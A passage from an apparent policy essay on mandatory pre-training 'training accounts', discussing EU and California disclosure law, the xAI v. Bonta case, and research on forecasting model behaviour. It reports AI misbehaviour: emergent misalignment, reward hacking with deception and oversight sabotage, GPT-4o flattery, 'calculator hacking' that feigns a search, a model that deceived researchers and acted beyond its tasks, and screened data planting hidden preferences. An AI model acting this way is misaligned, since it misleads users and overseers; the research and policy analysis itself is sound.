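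European rules do require forecasts of other things. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. The developer may learn this well before training ends, but the forecast concerns only the amount of computation. Signatories of the safety chapter also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk any of their models has reached, and may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. This estimate does concern capabilities, but it covers a company's future models in general and does not include reasons to expect that a given training run will produce the behaviour the company wants.

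A narrower duty to write training accounts could therefore build on existing law. The Commission can amend Annex XI as technology develops, and two more entries would supply most of what is missing: the behaviour the developer expects from each stage of training, and the test result that would show the expectation was wrong. The developer would have to write and date both entries before the stage began.

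### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Opponents of mandatory documentation have already challenged one such law in court. AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It is closer to a universal duty than any of the laws above, because it covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no size threshold or general exemption for open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It also covers people who substantially modify a system, which can include fine-tuning. If the student put the summariser online for Californians to use, they would have to publish a summary of its training data.

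California's training disclosure law lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. Most are factual, such as the datasets' sources, size and dates, and whether they contain personal information. One topic, how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, covers a small part of the reasoning in a training account.

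xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The company argued that the law takes its property by destroying trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed.

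### Trade secrets

In its complaint against California's training data law, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Whether a disclosure law takes that property depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the secrets when it developed them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, because developers had no warning of it then.

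xAI struggled to say what it would lose. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which Sokhansanj describes as high-level and general. If those satisfy the state, xAI would have to show why its summary must reveal more. On appeal, xAI replied that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

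Other companies complied easily, which also suggests that the law produces little useful information. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and a reader could hardly use it to predict how any one model might behave. Objections based on secrecy are weaker when a document reveals less, but so is the reason for requiring it.

A training account would be more sensitive than a list of data sources, since it explains why the developer thinks a method will work. Universalists have two good replies. The duty could apply only to future training, so that developers know about it before they do the work, and access to the account could be limited. Annex XI documents go to officials on request, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they can and keep the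 full text for five years. A small research group may still worry that a reviewer of its plan works for a competitor. Public registries for scientific studies often let researchers keep a plan private for a set time. A similar delay would postpone publication, but the reviewer would still be able to read the plan.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that American courts apply to laws requiring disclosure:

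- Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, the state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from the 1985 case *Zauderer* and covers disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive it.

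xAI asked for strict scrutiny, arguing that California's real aim was to influence what Grok says by exposing supposed bias in its data. Judge Bernal found nothing in the law to support this, and traced the language about bias to a union federation that had supported the bill. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He might have been inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the Supreme Court had kept *Zauderer* mostly to misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

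He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. But he said that evidence might yet show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing".

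The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. California argues that the law requires "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a supporting brief arguing that courts should review laws less strictly when they help accurate product information circulate, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision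 by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

### Why a forecast is harder to compel than a fact

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, and its ruling matters more for training accounts than AB 2013 does. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let the state keep requiring figures for a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but found that requiring figures for emissions elsewhere in its supply chain probably violates the First Amendment. SB 261 requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, and the court found the whole law probably unconstitutional.

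SB 261 failed largely because it requires opinions about the future. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarises the reasoning, companies would have to make predictive judgments about uncertain conditions, including new laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court contrasted this with factual reports of past emissions. It objected to "subjective ideological assessments", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The ruling is preliminary and may not survive further review.

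A developer could use this ruling against a required training account, because the account consists mainly of predictions. The state could reasonably answer that a developer forecasts the behaviour of its own model, much as a company reports its own emissions, and that a later test shows whether the forecast was right. Predicting that a model will copy fewer than five planted codes is plainly not ideological. A requirement to predict bias or harmful advice is more open to challenge, because the developer has to decide what counts as biased or harmful. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online businesses to report the risks their products pose to children, because the law made them "opine on" harmful content. Those reports were meant for the attorney general, not for publication, so keeping a training account confidential may not solve the problem.

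Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect each disclosure to a product. Under a law like this, a developer's training account would state its tests, pass marks and results, and leave out any general opinion about safety. The account would lose some of the reasoning that makes it useful, but it would keep the part that others can score.

A universal duty also faces a First Amendment problem. AB 2013 survived its first test because its summaries inform people who are choosing an AI model to use. A student who trains a model for a thesis and never releases it gives nobody a model to choose, so the state might have to satisfy strict scrutiny to compel documentation. The constitutional case for compulsion is therefore weakest for small academic models, which a universal duty would cover and a narrow one would not. Supporters of a universal duty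 can reply that the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves private conferences, journals and foundations free to set their own conditions. European regulators aren't bound by the First Amendment.

### Academic freedom

The objection from academic freedom doesn't depend on American law. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint", and the AI Act's preamble gives respect for freedom of science as a reason for its research exemption. If researchers must explain an experiment before running it, they could end up needing approval for the explanation, and reviewers tend to approve familiar ideas. The duty could also discourage the people who do the most useful safety research. Some of them deliberately train models to deceive or leak secrets, to find out how this happens and how to detect it, and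 they would have to name the harmful behaviour as the result they want.

Universalists reply that writing down an expectation doesn't prevent anyone from testing it. I think this is right only if the checker can do no more than confirm that the account exists and addresses the model in question. If a committee can refuse permission because it dislikes the forecast, the duty becomes a requirement to get a licence for research, and the objection applies in full. A university could avoid this by letting training start as soon as the researcher files the account.

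### Documents that reassure too much

A safety document can make people less careful. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. A safety case for the Nimrod had been completed shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the accident and that careful work would have found them. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and they ended up documenting what they already believed.

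The writer of a training account has a similar motive, because they usually want to start training. A reader might also assume that a passed test shows more than it does. The student's test checks for invented facts but not omissions, yet a hospital manager who saw only the word "passed" could easily conclude that the summaries were safe to give to patients.

Supporters of a universal duty reply that developers must state in a training account how the training could fail, and that a reader who sees a 60% chance of more invented facts is unlikely to be reassured. Without the document, the overconfidence would remain but the evidence of it would be lost. This reply answers the objection for people who read the whole account, but it does little for those who see only that one exists, and a universal duty would create many more such people. A sensible rule would forbid developers from presenting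 a filed account as a sign of approval.

### Testing instead of writing

Some opponents of compulsory accounts would put the same effort into testing models and inspecting the companies that train them. They argue that a developer's expectations matter little once an outsider can measure what the model does. A hospital would learn more about the summariser from the clinician's count of unsupported facts than from the student's forecast. Tests also work when a developer is dishonest or wrong, while an account depends on its author's candour and imagination. The argument is strongest for harms that appear quickly and that somebody has thought to test for.

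This argument is weaker when a later inspection depends on plans made before training. An inspector who receives the finished summariser can't run the student's check for leaked details without training another copy on the invented patients. Nobody can later measure behaviour that appears and disappears during training, either, unless the developer saved the intermediate versions.

An inspector can also use a developer's account to decide where to look for problems. A model may behave well in every standard test and still fail in a way its developer privately considered likely. EU law already combines documentation with testing. The AI Office can request a developer's documents, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

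Opponents could accept all this but support only a duty to register tests and save intermediate versions, with no duty to explain why training should work. That would be easier to write and to defend in court. But it would not have helped the student with the programming model, who could spot the missing reward for admitting failure only by trying to explain why the training would work.

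## Whether developers can foresee what training will produce

Explaining why training should work can reveal a fault in the plan, but the rest of a training account is informative only if its author can predict something about the result. Before an expensive run, a large company can accurately estimate how far the model's average error will fall, but it knows much less about how the model will treat its users.

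### Predicting the average error

A language model's loss is its error, −log p, averaged over many words, where p is the probability it gave to the right word. As developers use more computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. One common form is:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the amount of computation, and the developer estimates a, b and c by training a series of small models. No amount of computation would reduce the loss below c, because nobody can always guess the next word. The other term shrinks by the same proportion each time C grows tenfold. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut that term by 11%, and 10,000 times would cut it by 37%.

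OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss shortly after the main training run started, without using any partial results. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. GPT-4's final loss, measured on company code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction. OpenAI also successfully predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation.

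A developer could easily include a forecast like that in a training account, but it would be little help in predicting how the model will behave. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the typical probability the model gives the right word rises from about 13.5% to 15%. Two models could both have a loss of 1.9 even if one flatters its users and the other corrects them. The tiny model in *Natural Ungrokking* lost its rule about pronouns with no visible change in its error.

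### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

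*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether the effect was limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one subject and one kind of answer at a time, then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. Another model graded the replies, counting those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

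Training the model on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

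A developer who looked at that training data would reasonably have predicted bad advice about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey also failed to predict emergent misalignment.

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made harmful on purpose. Commercial developers have more reason to worry about models that learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning, by earning the reward without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this can also lead to broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that a model that cheated on real coding tasks deceived people more and did more to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious. So even a developer who predicted the cheating would not have known which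 other behaviors would accompany it.

The size of the effect depends on details that few people would think to include in an account of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates of misalignment vary with the dataset, the model and the training set-up. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length explained most of an apparent cure, in which a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once.

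Developers can't be certain what training will produce even if they screen the data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### Surprises in commercial models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

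The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and released it.

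A training account might well have prevented this. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Flattery was therefore an obvious risk for the account's author to list. The author would then have had to name a test for it, and would have found that there wasn't one. This is easy to say in hindsight, though. The author might equally have considered each change separately, as the company did, and found nothing wrong with any of them.

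OpenAI caught a more recent problem before release. In September 2026 it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks, according to *Journal* reporting relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

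Testing was enough to stop the release here, without an account of how the model was trained. But without a dated forecast, outsiders can't tell whether the deception surprised OpenAI. The company may have thought deception very unlikely, in which case it understood its own training poorly. Or it may have thought deception quite likely and trained the model anyway, hoping to correct it later.

### Attempts to forecast behaviour

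In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning before doing it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) contains more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a certain failure, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each failure. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, to imitate the position of a developer about to train something new.

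Leading AI models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a probability. On a version of the test where guessing would get 50% right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%.

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. An AI system read the training data and rated how consistently the data pushed a model towards the failure in question, and how strongly it pushed the model towards misbehaviour of any kind. A statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the same failure had followed other training runs and how prone the model already was to it. The method got 69.7% of its predictions right, with a Brier score of 0.134.

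Only about 22% of the possible failures in the test occurred, so answering 22% every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The method's error was only about a fifth lower than that, though it looks much better against the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The method has not been tested on reinforcement learning or on datasets of more than 1,000 examples. When the researchers used it to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of longer conversations found no clear benefit.

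Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how much training would change a model's behaviour. They used datasets that give a model a hidden preference, for instance for pandas, even though people and AI models had screened the examples, which appeared to have nothing to do with pandas. To forecast the change, they averaged the model's internal responses to the data before training on it, then added this average to the model's internal state while it answered test questions. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite.

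| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK would have been useful. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction, but it wouldn't have prepared anyone for a model that named him almost every time. The forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of settings and reported the best result, which a developer can't do before seeing the outcome.

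Li and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted before training. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

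These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern, but they are not a forecast. Li and colleagues averaged the harm over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation. They reported results from the layer of the network where the pattern was clearest, although it also appeared in many others. Above all, they predicted where harm would appear after training on data that other researchers already knew to be harmful, while a developer with new data needs to know whether it will cause harm at all.

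Forecasting is easier once the model exists. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model. The share of bad replies is used to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

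For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Forecasts made before training deserve considerable doubt if a company can be this far off when it already has the finished model.

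### Speculation presented as explanation

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) warns that machine learning papers often present speculation as explanation, which readers then trust because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts. Readers should be at least as doubtful about the reasons in a training account as about the explanations in these papers.

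Their main example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly how much the signals inside the network change during training. But they never specified how to measure this shift, so the claim was too vague to be true or false. Other researchers repeated it as well-known fact before some later work suggested that it was mistaken.

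Lipton and Steinhardt admit doing the same in their own papers. They accept speculation as long as researchers keep it separate from explanation. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, because it confined a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation".

Someone writing a training account today could easily make this mistake about emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. They concluded that training on wrong answers brings out a "misaligned persona". Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad data had very similar internal directions for misalignment.

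Li and colleagues dispute this. In one model, they found almost no similarity between the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

The persona explanation has far better support than internal covariate shift did, because researchers tested it by changing the model's internal activity. But a developer who expects no misalignment because the data contain no villains would be assuming that one side of an open dispute is right. Even a correct explanation of an old result may not predict a new one. In a talk on their work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) offered several measures to help explain why models become broadly misaligned instead of just learning to give bad advice, but acknowledged that they had not validated these measures as predictors.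 A developer giving an honest account would therefore state which reasons come from experiments and which are guesses.

### Whether surprises make accounts worthless

An opponent of training accounts could argue that they are pointless. On this view, if experts couldn't foresee that training on insecure code would produce a malicious chatbot, a student's expectations are guesswork, and a duty to file them would only make the guesses look official.

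This is a fair description of failures that nobody has yet thought of, but it is too pessimistic about known ones. Chen and colleagues' method did slightly better than the base rate, and flattery was a known risk of GPT-4o before the update. A forecast can also be useful when its author knows very little, because a developer who gives a 40% chance of more deception is admitting that they don't know whether the training is safe.

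Supporters of training accounts reply that predictions are worth recording because they may turn out to be wrong. The expert survey, for example, shows that the experts who answered it had not expected emergent misalignment. Without that record, researchers could easily believe that they had always expected it, now that Li and colleagues have described it as ordinary generalisation. Williams and colleagues also learned from a recorded error, in their case on calculator hacking. They found that it came mostly from differences between their simulation and the live service, and they have since changed the part of the simulation that they suspect was mainly responsible.

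The supporters are right if somebody runs a test that could contradict the prediction. A developer who trained a model on bad advice about cars and tested only its advice about cars would find what they expected. An account therefore also needs a prediction about what training should not change. The student with the medical summariser could predict that training will not make harmful answers to a fixed set of general questions more common. This is easy to check with a set as small as Wang and colleagues' 44 questions, and the check would reveal emergent misalignment even if the student had never heard of it. It would miss any change that the questions don't cover, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery.

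### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a developer makes three predictions before training, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%. The first two come true and the third doesn't. The Brier score is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²)/3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3 ≈ 0.14

which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the developer writes p, the score will on average be

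(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The developer can't change the second part, which is due to chance. The first part is zero only when p equals q. A developer who believes that a failure has a 30% chance but writes 10% to look safer adds 0.04 to the expected score.

However, developers can improve their scores by predicting obvious outcomes. If the developer in the example added ten predictions such as "the loss will fall", each at 99%, and all came true, the average would drop from 0.14 to about 0.03. Whoever scores the accounts can deal with this by setting some of the questions, or by comparing each developer with someone who knows only the base rates.

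Vague wording is a more serious problem, because it prevents scoring altogether. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Vague prediction | Why no result can contradict it | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| The model may occasionally flatter users. | "May" and "occasionally" fit both a model that never flatters and one that often does. | 80%: the model endorses fewer than 5 of a fixed set of 100 bad plans. |
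| The model will remain broadly aligned. | The developer can decide afterwards what counts as aligned. | 95%: harmful answers to a fixed set of questions rise by less than 2 percentage points. |
| Training should make the model more reliable at programming. | It names no measure of reliability and no point at which to check. | 70%: after the last pass through the data, the model solves at least 60% of the problems set aside. |

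People can still dispute whether a numerical prediction came true. In Chen and colleagues' test, a failure counted only if its increase was statistically significant and also larger than the change that harmless training had caused in the same model. They added the second condition because, with 200 questions, a shift of about half a percentage point could be statistically significant. A developer who hasn't set such a rule in advance can choose whether to call a small rise a failure or a fluctuation after seeing the result.

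The choice of grader can also affect the result. Li and colleagues had an AI model rate how harmful answers were, then rated 200 of them by hand. The two sets of ratings correlated only moderately, at about 0.6. A developer who specifies the questions and the pass mark in advance, but not the grader, can still pick a lenient grader after seeing the results.

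## Whether small and academic models need to be covered

Writing a forecast that specifies its questions, pass mark and grader takes some effort, and most people who train a model will never build one that could seriously hurt someone. A rule can safely exempt them if the size of a model or of its developer predicts the model's risk well enough that very few dangerous models are exempted. The exemption is worth having only if it also covers a great many harmless models.

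### Training computation as a guide to risk

Legislators like to use training computation to decide which models to cover because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without deciding what counts as dangerous. It is also a fair guide to general ability among language models from the same year.

Training computation is a much worse guide to capability over several years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the news bad for international agreements based on monitoring computation. A reply points out that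 Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, California's threshold is 10^26, so the state doesn't require a transparency report for some models that were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. If developers need k times less computation each year to reach a given ability, the requirement falls tenfold in

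log 10 / log k years

which is 3.3 years if k is 2, and 2.1 years if k is 3. After that, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt models that took 10^25 operations and could do everything the law's original targets could.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations for this reason, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage, and that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations that leading models use. The concern about smaller companies doesn't depend on the size of that gap, but Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest the gap is much smaller. Most of the year's Claude models were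 less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they exceeded it at all.

Another possibility is to measure what training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on a model's loss after pretraining, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. They want a way to pace AI development, but a documentation rule could use the same measure, which would take account of better algorithms. But loss after pretraining doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says teaches models to solve science problems and write code. It would also be useless for comparing a chatbot with a model of proteins.

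A developer's revenue is an even cruder guide. California's legislators raised their revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, to "address opposition concerns" rather than because they had measured the risk, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. The state may now widen its coverage. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent checks at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The summary refers to companies, so it is unclear whether the recommendations would cover university researchers.

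### Biological models

The best evidence against exempting small and academic models comes from biology. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from the research group Epoch AI, searched academic databases and found 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Many design proteins or small molecules that could become drugs. A smaller number predict the properties of pathogens, such as how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is.

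Universities produced the vast majority of biology-specific models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights, and the available estimates of their training computation range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Every model with an estimate is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and at least 100 times below California's. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological models depends more on good data than on computation, and that this may be especially true of abilities someone could misuse, so lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much.

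Few developers document any safeguard, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or restricting who can use the model.

| Models in Epoch AI's database | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 | 3.2% |
| The 72 most notable | 35% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All models except frontier language models | 1.4% |

The last figure is about 16 models. Risk assessments before release are just as rare. Only 2.5% of the models have one, and 60% of those are frontier language models. That leaves about a dozen biological models whose developers formally considered the risk. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, so practice seems to have changed little.

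These numbers show that developers seldom write about misuse, but some models, such as one that finds binding sites on a harmless protein, may need no safeguard. An AI system extracted most of the data from the papers and may have missed some safeguards, although Epoch's staff checked every one it reported. Nobody knows how dangerous the typical biological model is. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that basic measurements of what these models can do are missing, while researchers have built several tests of the biological risks from general-purpose AI.

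Exempting universities but not companies would leave most models uncovered but still cover many of the important ones, because companies made a much larger share of the 72 notable models than of the rest. Some important models come from other organisations, however. For example, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, made Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, with 40 billion weights. The institute assessed the risks before release and filtered certain viruses out of the training data.

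A small model can also become more dangerous without changing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that general-purpose AI may reduce the expertise needed to use a specialised biological tool. An AI agent can help choose the tool, format the request, interpret the output and fix problems. Recent tests indicate that agents can already do the early parts of this work with several tools. A developer who released a model in 2024 might reasonably have assumed that only trained biologists could use it.

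With a biological model, the greater danger is often that training succeeds and somebody misuses the result, whereas most of the failures discussed so far involve a model that doesn't do what its developer wanted. A training account for a biological model would therefore need to describe what another person could do with the model if it worked exactly as planned. The developer could still make predictions that others can score. For example, a developer who removes certain viruses from the training data could predict that the model will perform no better than chance on them, and test this before release.

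A documentation duty on the original developer alone would leave a gap. Epoch AI warns that anyone with the weights of a model trained without certain data can fine-tune it on that data and restore the missing ability. This takes very little computation, so an exemption for light fine-tuning would exempt what may be the most dangerous step in the model's history.

### Misbehaviour in small language models

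Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large model. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced it in a language model with 0.5 billion weights, one-sixteenth the size of the model in the medical summariser example. The effect can be strong after narrow fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that researchers had deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning them on medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 prompts outside the subject of its training, eight times each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

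Emergent misalignment can lead a small model to recommend robbing a bank, but it does not make the model better at robbing one. A model also needs considerable ability to cause the kind of catastrophe SB 53 covers, and a language model with 0.5 billion weights has little. It could still do harm on a smaller scale if many people relied on its advice, or if someone allowed it to delete files or send messages. Emergent misalignment therefore gives only weak grounds for worrying about every small model that someone trains, but it is a reason to worry about how people use them.

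### Models with no plausible route to serious harm

The main argument for exempting small and academic models is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, passed two million models in 2025, and many more are never shared. If 200 students on a course each train a network to recognise handwritten digits five times in a week, they produce 1,000 models, nearly as many as Epoch AI found in all of biology.

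Most classifiers can safely be exempted. A classifier assigns labels from a fixed list, so the worst it can do on its own is assign the wrong one. The exceptions are classifiers that people use to make decisions about other people, such as the face recognition systems that led Mitchell and colleagues to propose model cards.

It is harder to decide whether fine-tuned models should be covered. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of another, and 58 of these come from ESM-2, a family of protein models. The share is probably higher among language models, because few people can afford to pretrain one. Nearly all of a fine-tuned model's abilities come from the original, which is a good reason not to ask for a complete account of both. But fine-tuning can undo a safeguard or cause emergent misalignment, so a model can be harmful even if it has had little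 additional training.

### Finding dangerous models and learning from harmless ones

Some small models may be dangerous themselves, and others may help researchers understand larger ones. These two reasons for covering small models call for different rules.

Sampling is a poor way to find dangerous models. Suppose that one small model in 10,000 is dangerous. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one is

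1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

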